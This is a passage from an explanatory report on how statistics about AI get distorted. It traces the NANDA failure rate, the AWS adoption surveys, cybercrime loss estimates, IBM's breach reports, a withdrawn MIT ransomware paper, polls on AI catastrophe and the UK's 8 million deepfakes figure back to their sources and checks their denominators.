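The report is often said to have caused a fall in technology shares. Fortune's *Just don't call it an AI bubble* (2025) reports that the Nasdaq index closed 1.4% down on 19 August, the day after Estrada's article. This was its biggest one-day drop in three weeks. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 3.5% and the software company Palantir lost 9.4%.

The sell-off had other possible causes. Fortune (2025) wrote that the report appeared to have sparked it "in part", and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had potentially deepened it by suggesting that investors were overexcited about AI. Fortune also mentioned a third possible cause, an investment researcher's renewed bearish stance.

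There is some direct evidence that the report worried investors. Tairov cites a trader close to a large American technology fund who told the *Financial Times*, "This story scares people." A quote from one anonymous trader can show that people were discussing the report, but not how much of the fall it caused. Kahn thought investors were already looking for reasons to sell. He pointed out that earlier surveys with similar failure rates had not moved the market, including one by the consultancy Capgemini that found 88% of pilots never reached production.

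The fall did not turn into a slump. According to Fortune's *Tech stocks head south* (2025), the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, ended August down only 0.16%. It had been up about 1% for the month until the last trading day, when it lost 1.22%. The report probably contributed to a bad day for technology shares, but nobody can say how much, and Wiblin's phrase "moved markets" makes the link sound more certain than it is.

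### What the authors stood to gain

Challapally and colleagues blame the failures mainly on AI tools that do not learn from feedback or remember earlier work. Their solution is agentic AI, meaning AI agents with lasting memory. They name NANDA as one of the frameworks that will determine which suppliers succeed, and warn companies that the window to act is "rapidly narrowing".

According to Wiblin, all four authors worked on such systems. One was an MIT professor and one a postdoctoral researcher, both developing frameworks for AI agents. The third was a product manager for AI agents at Microsoft, and the fourth had founded a start-up in the field. Wiblin calls the conflicts "hidden", which is only partly fair, because the report mentions the link to NANDA and explains what NANDA builds. But it does not give the authors' jobs or point out that they could benefit from the advice. A disclaimer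 states only that their views are not those of their employers.

Kahn raised the same concern at the time, noting that NANDA might have an incentive to suggest that current AI methods were not working. But he saw "no indication" that it had skewed the results or framed them in a particular light. His view that the results were not skewed is reasonable, since nobody has produced evidence that the researchers altered any answers. His view of the framing is harder to accept, because they worked out the pilot success rate for chatbots but left it out for custom tools, where it would have undercut their headline.

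Carelessness could also explain the omission. The report refers to eight major sectors in one place and nine in another, a mistake that benefits nobody. It also includes the interview questions, which are mostly neutral, and warnings on several charts. Some findings are awkward for anyone who sells custom AI, such as a lawyer's preference for ChatGPT over a specialised tool that had cost the firm $50,000.

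The researchers' interests are more likely to have influenced their diagnosis of why pilots fail. When they asked what stopped pilots from expanding, respondents ranked unwillingness to adopt new tools first and concerns about the quality of the AI's output second. Wiblin mentions only the first. Challapally and colleagues attribute the second mostly to a lack of memory and learning, which agentic systems are supposed to fix. They have some evidence for this, since 66% of executives wanted systems that learn from feedback. But people who build such systems are more likely than others to find that explanation convincing.

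The critics have interests too. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, sells research on cloud technology and was building a database of more than 130 successful corporate AI projects. Raynovich used it to argue that a 95% failure rate was impossible, though he admitted that a collection of successes is biased. The database cannot refute the claim, because 130 successes are compatible with any number of failures. His commercial interest does not weaken his objection to the chart.

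### A sponsor who gains from high adoption

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has the opposite interest because it sells AI services. Every year it pays the research firm Strand Partners to survey European businesses, and the resulting AI adoption rates are far higher than those from Eurostat's survey of firms.

Strand Partners' *Unlocking Europe's AI Potential in the Digital Decade* (2024) put AI adoption at 33% of businesses in 2023. The next two editions put it at 42% and 54%, according to Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake* and *Majority of European businesses now use AI*. EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises* gives the official rates for 2023 and 2024.

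| Year | AWS surveys | Eurostat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 8.0% | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 42% | 13.5% | 3.1 |
| 2025 | 54% | 20.0% | 2.7 |

The last row is approximate, because AWS published the 54% in 2026 without a survey date in its announcement.

Strand Partners explained its "more ambitious" picture in 2024 by noting that the European Commission was still using data from 2021. That was a fair point about the Commission's report, but newer data did not eliminate the difference. Eurostat's own figure for 2023 was only 8.0%.

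The choice of countries can't explain much either. Strand Partners' *Detailed Methodology* for the first of these surveys lists 14 countries, including Britain, Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU. The list leaves out Romania and Bulgaria, where few firms use AI. But even Denmark, the EU country with the highest official rate in 2024, reached only 27.6%, compared with the 42% that AWS reported for Europe as a whole.

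Firm size should make the gap smaller, because Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms, and a survey that includes them in proportion to their numbers should find a lower rate than Eurostat does.

A more likely explanation is who answered the survey. Strand Partners surveyed about 1,000 founders, chief executives and other top executives in each country through online panels and weighted the answers. Weighting can correct the mix of company sizes, sectors and regions, but not for other ways in which founders who join online panels differ from founders in general.

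Comparing businesses by size supports this explanation. In the 2026 AWS survey, 54% of small and medium-sized businesses used AI and 53% of large ones did, according to Superintelligence's newsletter *Special Report* (2026). Eurostat found a gap of 38 percentage points between large and smaller firms in 2025, and official American surveys show the same pattern. So the smaller businesses in the AWS survey are probably unusual, or they count much lighter use as using AI.

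The newsletter also states that the 54% includes businesses that use AI in any form, even email filters and spell-checkers. That would explain a large part of the gap, but Amazon's announcement doesn't include this definition. The company has also changed its wording. In 2024, it said 33% of businesses "have adopted" AI, and a year later it described the same 33% as "consistently using" it.

AWS reported growth of 32% between 2022 and 2023, from 25% to 33% of businesses. The 25% figure came from a different research firm, Public First, so the change of firm may explain part of the increase.

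Amazon's 2025 announcement turned the next increase into a more memorable figure, five businesses adopting AI every minute. A footnote gives the calculation. Adoption rose by 9 percentage points, and the EU has 32 million enterprises:

0.09 × 32,000,000 / 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ 5.5 businesses a minute

The arithmetic is correct, but it takes a change measured among panel members in several countries, some outside the EU, and applies it to every enterprise in the EU. The same calculation with Eurostat's increase of 5.5 percentage points gives 3.3 a minute. That figure is also unreliable, because Eurostat's rate excludes the smallest firms, which are the great majority of the 32 million.

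Other organisations then overstated the AWS figures. The headline of Reuters' *Over a third of EU firms adopt AI* (2024) rounded up 33%, which is slightly less than a third. The World Economic Forum did the same in *More than a third of European businesses have adopted AI*, and said continued growth in AI use would add $3.4 trillion to the EU economy by 2030. Strand Partners had estimated €3.4 trillion for digital technology as a whole, including €600 billion from faster AI adoption.

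Digital Watch's *Netherlands leads Europe's accelerating AI race* bases its headline on an AWS survey in which 61% of Dutch companies used AI, compared with 54% in Europe. That result puts the Netherlands above the European average but doesn't show that it leads, and Denmark ranks first in Eurostat's figures.

### Why sponsorship is a reason to check

AWS has clear interests in how people see these results. The foreword to the 2024 report recommends several Amazon products by name. The later announcements call for governments to cut the cost of complying with regulation and use more AI in public services, which could bring AWS new business. High adoption figures make AI look like something competitors already have, and the obstacles reported in the survey support the requests to governments.

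But we can't tell from a sponsor's interest whether a figure is too high. Google, which also sells AI in Europe, commissioned a report from the polling firm Ipsos on how to increase adoption. The report, *Making AI work for Europe* (Decastro and Bransden, 2026), reviewed about 70 studies and chose Eurostat's 20% as a reliable basis. A low figure can suit a seller as well as a high one, because it suggests that Europe is falling behind and needs help. The choice of 20% therefore doesn't prove that the report was independent, but it does show that a sponsored report can use the official figure.

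Surveys without a commercial sponsor also produce high figures, such as the Atlanta Fed's 78%. If AWS had published that figure, many readers would have blamed AWS's commercial interest and missed how weighting and a long list of technologies affected the result.

These cases suggest where to look for errors when the producer of a statistic has something to gain, though they are too few to show how often funding changes a result. In the NANDA report, the mistake was in the denominator, and a reader could find it by adding up one chart. In the AWS surveys, the likely problems are the respondents and the definition of use, and the best test was a comparison with a survey that draws its sample differently.

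Readers who discard sponsored surveys altogether also lose useful results. In the 2026 AWS survey, only 22% of the businesses that used AI were advanced users, such as those that had built it into core processes or developed their own systems. As a share of all businesses in the survey, that is

0.54 × 0.22 ≈ 12%.

The same calculation for the previous year gives about 9%. These rates have the same sampling problems as the 54%, but they are a better measure of serious AI use than a headline figure that may count spell-checkers as AI.

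## Checking figures about attacks, losses and danger

An adoption survey that is off by a few percentage points is still useful, because a large share of firms use AI in some way. Small errors matter more in surveys about attacks and losses, because most respondents have nothing to report and a handful of mistaken or dishonest answers can outnumber the true ones. A few victims suffer most of the losses, and a sample can easily miss them. Some victims never learn of the attack, and those who do often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. Many of the organisations that publish the results also sell protection against attacks.

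### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Two researchers at Microsoft, Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explained why estimates of losses from cybercrime go wrong so easily. Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 people how much they lost to identity theft, and one of them falsely claims $50,000. That claim adds $50 to the average loss per person. To get a national total, the firm multiplies the average by the number of adults, say 200 million:

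$50,000 / 1,000 × 200,000,000 = $10 billion

Each respondent stands for 200,000 adults, so a single false claim of $7,500 would add $1.5 billion to the estimated losses. Five claims totaling $250,000 would add $50 billion.

False answers of this kind don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss of less than zero. In a survey of 1,000 people, a victim who forgets a $500 loss lowers the average by 50 cents, but there is no limit to how far an exaggeration can raise it.

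Even in official surveys, one or two answers can greatly change a national estimate. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft and put national losses at $15.6 billion. It had discarded two answers, one of them apparently a claim to have lost $999,999 in a "theft of intellectual property". Including both would have raised the estimate by $37.3 billion. The Commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so unless identity theft fell sharply and then recovered, the figures are mostly noise. Recording mistakes can also distort an estimate. In a 1983 survey of household finances, one wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion to the estimated wealth of the United States, an error of about 10%.

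Survey estimates of total losses can be unreliable even when every answer is honest and accurate, because losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very large values make up much of the total. American wealth is also heavy-tailed. The richest 1% of households own about a third of it, so an estimate of that third from a random sample of 1,000 households would depend on about ten answers.

A quick test for this is to compare the mean loss with the median, the loss of the victim in the middle. The two are close if most victims lose similar amounts. In a 2007 Gartner survey on phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), the mean was $857 and the median $200. Among complaints that the Internet Crime Complaint Center referred to the American police, the mean was $5,580 and the median $575. Florêncio and Herley calculated that if losses follow the same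 kind of curve as wealth, a gap that wide means the top 1% of victims account for 78% of the losses.

Exaggeration could produce the same pattern, but it is probably not the whole explanation. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) used a database of identity-theft incidents instead of a survey, and found that incident sizes were also very unequal, in every period and in both public and private organisations.

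Rarity makes everything worse. If 2% of people are victims, a survey of 1,000 finds only 20 of them. With losses as concentrated as American wealth, nearly half of the estimate then depends on one person. One survey by the research firm Javelin reached 4,000 people, of whom 4.25% had suffered identity theft, and 1.7% of those victims blamed phishing:

4,000 × 0.0425 × 0.017 ≈ 3 people

Victims may also be more willing than others to answer a survey about the crime. Suppose 1% of people are victims, and half of the victims respond but only a tenth of everyone else does. Victims will then make up about 4.8% of respondents, almost five times their true share. Florêncio and Herley suspected this bias in Gartner's phishing survey, which found about ten times as many victims as studies that did not rely on surveys.

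They concluded that nobody should put any faith in the loss surveys available at the time. That is fair for dollar totals, but it doesn't apply to every survey figure about security. In a survey of 1,000 people, one false answer can change a percentage by only 0.1 percentage points. Percentages for rare events can still be badly wrong, because bogus respondents can outnumber real victims, as in the earlier example about AI accidents.

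### What medians, trimming and verification can repair

Statisticians have several ways to stop one answer from dominating an estimate, and each has a drawback. For example, a survey of 1,000 adults might find 20 victims, of whom 19 lost $500 each and one reports a loss of $50,000. The average loss across all respondents is $59.50, which gives a national total of $11.9 billion in a country of 200 million adults.

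The median loss among the victims is $500 whether or not the large claim is true. It describes the typical victim's loss well but is a poor basis for estimating the total. Two percent of 200 million adults is 4 million victims, and 4 million × $500 is only $2 billion. If the large claim is true, this calculation leaves out most of the money lost.

Trimming means removing the most extreme answers before calculating the average. Removing the top 5% of victims, here one person, lowers the total to $1.9 billion. Trimming is right if that person made the loss up, but if the loss was real, it discards 84% of the reported losses. When losses are heavy-tailed, the large ones are usually the ones that matter.

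Only verification can tell these two cases apart. An interviewer could call the person back and ask for a bank statement or a police report, which takes little work for a single answer. Even if the answer is genuine, the estimate still rests on one person. The Wilson interval from the previous section gives a range of about 0.02% to 0.56% for the share of adults with a loss like this one. For 200 million adults, that is between 35,000 and 1.1 million people, with losses of about $2 billion to $56 billion.

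Narrowing that range requires either a far larger sample or one that deliberately includes more of the people with the most to report. The American survey of household finances takes the second approach, adding a separate sample of 438 very wealthy households to a sample of 3,824 drawn with equal probability. A survey of companies could similarly add a separate sample of the largest firms.

Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring any loss estimate published without a median or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are. When a press release gives only an average loss per company, a reader can't tell whether hundreds of companies lost money or only two did.

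### The 97% in IBM's breach report

IBM, which sells security software, sponsors a yearly study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The method is better than that of many vendor surveys. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon interviewed 3,470 people with first-hand knowledge of breaches at 600 organisations. Each breach involved between 2,960 and 113,620 stolen or exposed records. Leaving out the largest breaches prevents any single one from dominating the average cost of $4.44 million, but it also means that multiplying this average by the number of breaches worldwide would not give a reliable total.

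In its press release, IBM (2025) announced that 13% of organisations had reported breaches of AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI, meaning limits on who and what can use an AI system. The denominators are much smaller than the headline suggests:

- 13% of 600 is about 78 organisations.
- 97% of 78 is about 76 organisations.

The 97% figure means that about 76 of 78 organisations lacked the controls. If the 78 were a random sample, the Wilson interval would run from 91% to 99%, so the small sample is a minor weakness here. It matters more what the two percentages describe.

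All 600 organisations were included in the study because they had suffered a data breach, so the 13% is a share of breached organisations only. If one organisation in ten has a breach in a given year, and the 600 are typical of those, about 1.3% of all organisations had a breach involving their AI. IBM mentions further down in the release that the study covers breached organisations, but refers only to "organizations" in the headline.

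The 97% has no comparison group. IBM wrote in the release that ungoverned AI systems are "more likely to be breached", but a high share of victims without controls isn't enough to show this. If 97% of the other 522 organisations also lacked controls, the controls would have made no difference.

The 2026 edition allows a rough comparison. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a summary by an American law firm, 21% of the breaches involved the organisation's AI, and 92% of the organisations affected lacked proper AI access controls. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, from an association of security professionals, adds that 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models at all. If the 40% covers all 602 organisations in the study, the figures work out like this:

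| | With AI access controls | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 241 | 361 |
| Breaches involving their AI | 10 | 116 |
| Share | 4% | 32% |

On these numbers, organisations without controls were about eight times as likely to have had a breach of their AI. That supports IBM's claim but probably overstates the effect. "Proper" controls may be a stricter test than having controls "at all", so some of the 116 may belong in the first column. A manager whose AI system has just been breached is also unlikely to describe its controls as proper. Organisations with good access controls tend to be careful in other ways too, so the controls may not explain the whole difference.

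### Comparing IBM's 2025 and 2026 editions

The two editions of IBM's study had almost the same number of organisations, which makes a comparison tempting.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations, all of them breached | 600 | 602 |
| Breach of an AI model or application | 13% (about 78) | 21% (about 126) |
| Lacking AI access controls, among those | 97% (about 76) | 92% (about 116) |
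| Attackers used AI | 16% of breaches | 25% of malicious breaches |
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |

The fall from 97% to 92% could easily be due to chance. The Wilson interval for the 2026 figure is 86% to 96%, which overlaps with the 2025 interval. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches* (Joos, 2026) reported the newer figure without the older one, so its readers would not learn whether the situation had changed.

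The rise from 13% to 21% is too large to be chance in a random sample of this size, but it doesn't prove that AI systems became easier to attack. Companies were using more AI, so more of them had AI systems to breach. In 2025, another 8% of organisations did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI. If all of them had been victims, the 2025 figure would have been 21%, the same as a year later. That is an extreme assumption, but better detection could explain part of the increase.

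The figures for attackers who use AI are harder to compare. IBM (2026) announced that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", a 56% increase over the previous year. The 2025 figure was 16%, and 16% × 1.56 ≈ 25%, so IBM evidently compared the two directly. But in 2025 IBM described the 16% as a share of all the breaches it studied, and only 51% of those were malicious, while the rest came from human error or IT failures.

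The average costs show that the 2026 figure covers only malicious breaches. Joos gives an average of $6.04 million where the attackers used AI and $5.03 million where they did not. The average for all breaches was lower than both, at $4.99 million. This is possible only if the total includes a third, cheaper group, presumably the errors and IT failures.

If the 16% was a share of all breaches, as IBM wrote, then attackers used AI in 0.16 / 0.51 ≈ 31% of malicious breaches in 2025, and that share later fell to 25%. If IBM described the 2025 figure loosely and it covered only malicious breaches, the 56% increase is correct. The second explanation seems more likely to me, since one research firm ran both studies, but a growth figure shouldn't depend on a guess about its denominator.

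Respondents had to judge whether the attackers had used AI. A deepfake of the chief executive's voice is fairly obvious once someone has discovered the fraud, but a well-written phishing email could come from a chatbot or from a careful criminal. According to Baker Donelson, deepfake impersonation was the most common type of AI attack in 2026, at 45%, while AI-generated phishing made up 19%. A year earlier, IBM had put phishing first at 37%, just ahead of deepfakes at 35%. Criminals may have changed their methods, or victims may notice deepfakes more easily than AI-written emails.

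Some of these figures changed again when others repeated them:

- Baker Donelson turned one in four malicious breaches into "more than one in four organizations". If about half of the breaches in 2026 were malicious, as in 2025, the share of organisations in the study was closer to one in eight.
- The firm's heading also says that AI-driven attacks increased by 56%. IBM's figure was an increase in a share. The number of attacks could have risen by much more or much less.
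- ASIS International's headline gives $6 million as the average cost of a data breach. That is the average for AI-enabled breaches, and the average for all breaches was about $1 million lower.

IBM's 2026 release includes another comparison between unlike groups. It reports that 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning of the most advanced AI models' hacking abilities, but only 64% after suffering a breach. The 64% comes from the main study of 602 organisations. The 85% comes from a follow-up in May 2026. Of the original 602 organisations, 456 replied, and only 356 of those had heard about such models. If the 85% is a share of the 356, as the wording suggests, it represents about 303 organisations, or half of the original 602. Organisations that follow news about AI and hacking were probably already more inclined to spend on security.

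Under a heading about higher risk, IBM also reports that 62% of AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. The figure is evidence of higher risk only if those sectors made up less than 62% of the organisations in the study.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

IBM at least asked about individual breaches. In the spring of 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), instead classified attacks by who had carried them out. It stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up or steal an organisation's data and demand payment (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Two of the four authors belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school. The other two worked for the security company Safe Security, one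 of them as a co-founder.

More precisely, the claim is that "threat actors utilizing AI" were responsible for 80.83% of recorded attacks, or 2,272 out of 2,811. A threat actor is a criminal gang or other attacker. The researchers listed groups that they believed to use AI and counted every attack by those groups. They give no sign of having checked whether each attack involved AI. Under this method, all of a gang's attacks would count as AI-driven even if it had used a chatbot only once, to translate a ransom note.

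The paper gives weak evidence that the groups used AI at all. For six of the eight groups counted, it cites sources whose titles do not mention AI, such as a US government "LockBit overview". For Akira, it cites a website whose headline predicts that the group is "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but Siegel and colleagues counted all 314 of Akira's 2024 attacks. Only the source for FunkSec, from the security firm Check Point, has a title that describes the group as already using AI. FunkSec carried out 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or 2.6%. For a longer list of 29 attackers, including all eight groups, the paper also cites a Microsoft blog post and a page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

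The denominator is wrong as well. A later table in the paper lists ten ransomware groups whose 2024 attacks add up to 2,811, the same number as the "total recorded ransomware events". That total therefore leaves out attacks by all other groups and covers only 2024, although the text gives the period as 2023–2024. The eight groups labelled as AI users account for 2,272 of the attacks, and the other two, Play and Medusa, for 539. But the table's title describes all ten as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

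Elsewhere in the paper, Siegel and colleagues write that the top ten groups account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If so, the eight groups carried out about 0.81 × 0.80 ≈ 65% of them. Even if the definition is accepted, the headline figure should be 15 points lower.

Security researchers criticized the paper in late 2025. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes Kevin Beaumont, who called it "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that it described, without evidence, almost every major ransomware group as using AI. He said he monitored many of these groups and knew this was untrue. He also pointed out that the paper treated Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, said he laughed at the title and even harder at the methodology.

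MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Techzine reports that the school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. The post, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, now carries an editor's note about the removal of references to the paper. Michael Siegel, the paper's lead author, told reporters that its main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable, but the paper's subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", gave a specific figure.

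By then the figure had spread. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers of a security news site that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and that AI had "powered" the attacks. Çelebi (2025) published the claim in *MIT Sloan* on the same day, and Rosenquist (2025) repeated it on a security blog with a link to the full paper. TechRadar had also repeated it in *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. In its later article on the withdrawal, TechRadar mentioned that "several outlets" had cited the paper, but not that it was one of them.

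The jump from "groups that use AI" to "AI-driven attacks" is already in the paper's title, whereas careless journalists distorted the failure rates in earlier sections. MIT's name probably discouraged people from checking the figure, as it did with the NANDA report, although anyone with the paper and a calculator could have found the problem with the denominator.

Some criminals do use AI. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This is much better evidence, because the company could see what the users had asked its model to do. But it can't be used to work out what share of all attacks involve AI, because it covers only the users Anthropic caught and leaves out criminals who used other companies' models or no AI at all.

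### Growth without a starting number

The identity-verification company Onfido announced in late 2023 that attempts at fraud with deepfakes had risen by 3,000% in a year. That means 31 times as many attempts, which could be a rise from 10 to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. Without the starting number, a reader can't judge how serious the problem is. Large percentage increases are easiest to reach from a small base, so they are common in the early years of any new crime.

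Even with a starting number, a count like Onfido's covers only the attempts a company detects among its own customers. It rises if criminals make more attempts, but also if the company signs up more customers or improves its software. The share of identity checks that involve a deepfake would be more informative, since it at least accounts for growth in the number of customers.

The ransomware paper applied a growth rate for phishing emails in general to AI-generated ones. Siegel and colleagues wrote that AI-generated phishing emails had increased by over 1,000% since 2022. They cited a press release from the security company SlashNext, whose title reports a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. The title describes this increase as signalling "a new era of cybercrime fueled by generative AI", but doesn't include a figure for emails written by AI.

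### Polls about catastrophe

Nobody can check polls about whether AI will destroy humanity against past events, so these polls measure only opinion. In June 2023, the Yale School of Management polled 119 chief executives at one of its events, and 50 of them (42%) said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The respondents were a convenience sample of those attending, and running a large company does not make someone an expert on AI.

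The word "could" matters even more than the sample. An executive who thinks the chance is 1% and one who thinks it is 90% can both truthfully agree that AI could destroy humanity, so the poll does not show that 42% of chief executives expect a catastrophe.

AI Impacts, an American research group, avoids this problem by asking for probabilities. It surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2022, 738 of them replied, a response rate of about 17%. Of those who answered the relevant question, 48% put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. This result is one source of the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

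Another question, about people losing control of advanced AI, had a median answer of 10%. Half of the answers were therefore 10% or higher, which again supports a claim about "half of researchers". But the median for the broader question about extremely bad outcomes was only 5%, so a writer could choose between two equally accurate headlines, one giving twice the probability of the other.

"Half of researchers" also leaves out that only 17% of the people invited replied. If every respondent had answered the question, the 48% would be about 8% of those contacted (0.48 × 0.17 ≈ 0.08). The 83% who did not reply may hold similar or very different views.

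The next survey, in late 2023, had far more respondents (2,778), but its response rate was about 15%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. The claim about half of researchers therefore holds only at the upper end of that range.

Wording had a much greater effect on the respondents' forecasts of progress. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The date for a 50% chance of full automation of every *occupation* was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have settled views on the subject.

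Critics have argued that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to take part in the survey. The surveyors tried to limit this bias by paying participants and revealing little in the invitation about the questions. These precautions are sensible but can't rule out the bias, because a researcher could still recognise the name AI Impacts and guess what the survey was about.

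## How company estimates become government figures

Governments often lack data of their own on new subjects such as fake media, so they borrow figures from companies. Journalists and other companies then cite the government, and the original estimate starts to look like an official statistic. Figures about deepfakes (images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to seem real) are a good example because the documents are public and the wording changed in small steps.

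### Eight million deepfakes

The British government has stated that people shared around 8 million deepfakes in 2025. The tracing steps from the section on failure rates lead back to a company's forecast for a different year:

- *May 2023.* Reuters published an estimate by DeepMedia, a company working on tools to detect synthetic media. The version reprinted as The Star's *Elections colliding with AI boom* gives a worldwide total for 2023 of about 500,000 fake videos and voice recordings that "will be shared" on social media.
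- *By February 2025.* The Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a British government unit that connects officials and police with technology companies, described its work on detection in the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*. ACE gave "a projected eight million" for 2025 and compared it with 500,000 two years earlier.
- *July 2025.* Negreiro (2025), in *Children and deepfakes*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, repeated the projection in almost the same words.
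- *5 February 2026.* In the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, the 8 million deepfakes "are estimated to have been shared".
- *The same day.* Reuters' *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* credited the number to "government figures".
- *19 February 2026.* In the UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, around 8 million deepfakes "were shared".

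None of the three British pages cites a source. The figure very probably comes from DeepMedia's estimate, because the number and the year both match. If so, ACE presented a forecast as a fact when it wrote "up from 500,000 in 2023", since DeepMedia made its estimate seven months before that year ended.

The 8 million figure was similarly presented first as a projection, then as an estimate, and two weeks later without qualification. The number never changed, although a count or new estimate of the deepfakes of 2025 would be unlikely to match exactly the total that ACE had projected about a year earlier.

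The definition of "deepfake" also broadened. DeepMedia's estimate covered videos and voice recordings on social media. In February 2026 the government defined deepfakes as "AI-generated fake images, videos and audio designed to deceive" and did not mention social media. Including still images greatly increases the count, because software can produce them so quickly. In 2023, one website claimed to have "undressed" people in 350,000 photos, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. If that is true, that website had made 70% as many fakes as DeepMedia expected on social media worldwide that year.

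The official total may therefore be far too low under the government's own definition, so a borrowed figure is not always an exaggeration. The larger problem here is that nobody can say what the figure includes.

### Who projected the eight million?

DeepMedia gave Reuters no figure for 2025, so somebody else may have made the projection. The arithmetic offers a clue. Doubling 500,000 four times gives exactly 8 million:

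500,000 × 2⁴ = 8,000,000

The official figure implies four doublings in two years, or one every six months. That matches the slower end of the range DeepMedia (2023) gave a workshop, where it said AI-generated content was increasing "2x every 3-6 months". The faster end would give eight doublings and 128 million deepfakes. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold in a year, which would also fit the growth rates DeepMedia gave Reuters. It had found three times as many video deepfakes and eight times as many voice deepfakes as in the same period of 2022.

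*The Emerging Threat Landscape*, a report by Proofly, a company that works on deepfakes, credits the 500,000 to DeepMedia. It describes the 8 million as "consistent with deepfakes doubling every six months", but doesn't say who made the projection. Bright Defense's *Deepfake Statistics* credits both numbers to "DeepMedia via Reuters", although the Reuters article contains only the 500,000. Doubling the 500,000 every six months explains the 8 million well, but it is a conjecture that the projection was made this way. Another calculation could have produced the number, and DeepMedia may have published the projection elsewhere.

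Doubling every six months was already a familiar idea. Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), a report by the EU's police agency, cites a count by the detection company Sensity, which found 85,047 deepfake videos in December 2020 and said the number was doubling every six months. Had that continued for three years, there would have been

85,047 × 2⁶ ≈ 5.4 million

deepfake videos by the end of 2023. Another company, Security Hero, put the total for 2023 at 95,820. The two companies may have searched in different ways, so this doesn't show that growth had nearly stopped. But it does show that extending a growth rate for several years can give a result more than 50 times higher than somebody else's count.

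### How companies came to cite the government

Once the number appeared on a government website, companies that sell protection against deepfakes could cite it as independent evidence. In *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes*, Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, credited the projection to "a recent UK government study". ACE had published a "case study" describing its own projects, which mentioned the number only as background. Dropping the word "case" made it sound as if the government had researched the question.

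Colman added that the number was small compared with what Reality Defender had seen, but gave no figure. The 1,500% increase in the title is correct for the whole two years, since 8 million is 16 times 500,000.

The annual growth rate is often wrong. *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (Lyu, 2025) attributes the estimate to the security company DeepStrike and puts annual growth at nearly 900%. But a sixteenfold increase in two years is a fourfold increase each year, or 300% growth. At 900%, the number would grow tenfold each year, and 500,000 deepfakes would have become 50 million by 2025. The 900% may come from a different claim, since O'Reilly's book chapter *The Impact of Synthetic Content* attributes a figure of 900% growth between 2022 and 2023 to the World Economic Forum.

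Lyu was repeating a number from a company, which had taken it from somebody else. Many readers would still trust the article, because Lyu is a professor of computer science who researches deepfakes. Khalil (2025) has since corrected both points in *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, DeepStrike's own statistics page. In a version updated in November 2026, Khalil explains that earlier versions had repeated the British estimate, which is why some articles credit DeepStrike, and that the numbers imply fourfold annual growth.

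Khalil names the British government as the source of the 8 million figure, but the government got it from DeepMedia. A reader who traced the figure back from Lyu's article would go from a professor to a security company to a government without finding any data. Khalil also warns that no authoritative system counts every deepfake on the internet, and that a number of files can't be compared with a number of attacks or victims. Although DeepStrike sells security testing, it now presents the figure more cautiously than the British government does.

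Other sources repeat the claim less precisely. IBTimes UK's *Celebrity Deepfake Scams Explode as AI Passes 8M Files* attributes to DeepStrike a projection that "global deepfake production" would exceed 8 million files in 2025. Production is broader than sharing, because people make many deepfakes that they never post. The headline also presents the projection as something that has already happened.

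### The claim that 98% of deepfakes are pornographic

After the 8 million figure, the European Parliament's briefing cites the European Commission, the EU's executive, for the claim that pornography makes up about 98% of deepfakes. That figure comes from Security Hero, and the Commission had not counted any deepfakes either. A similar figure had come from an Amsterdam company four years earlier.

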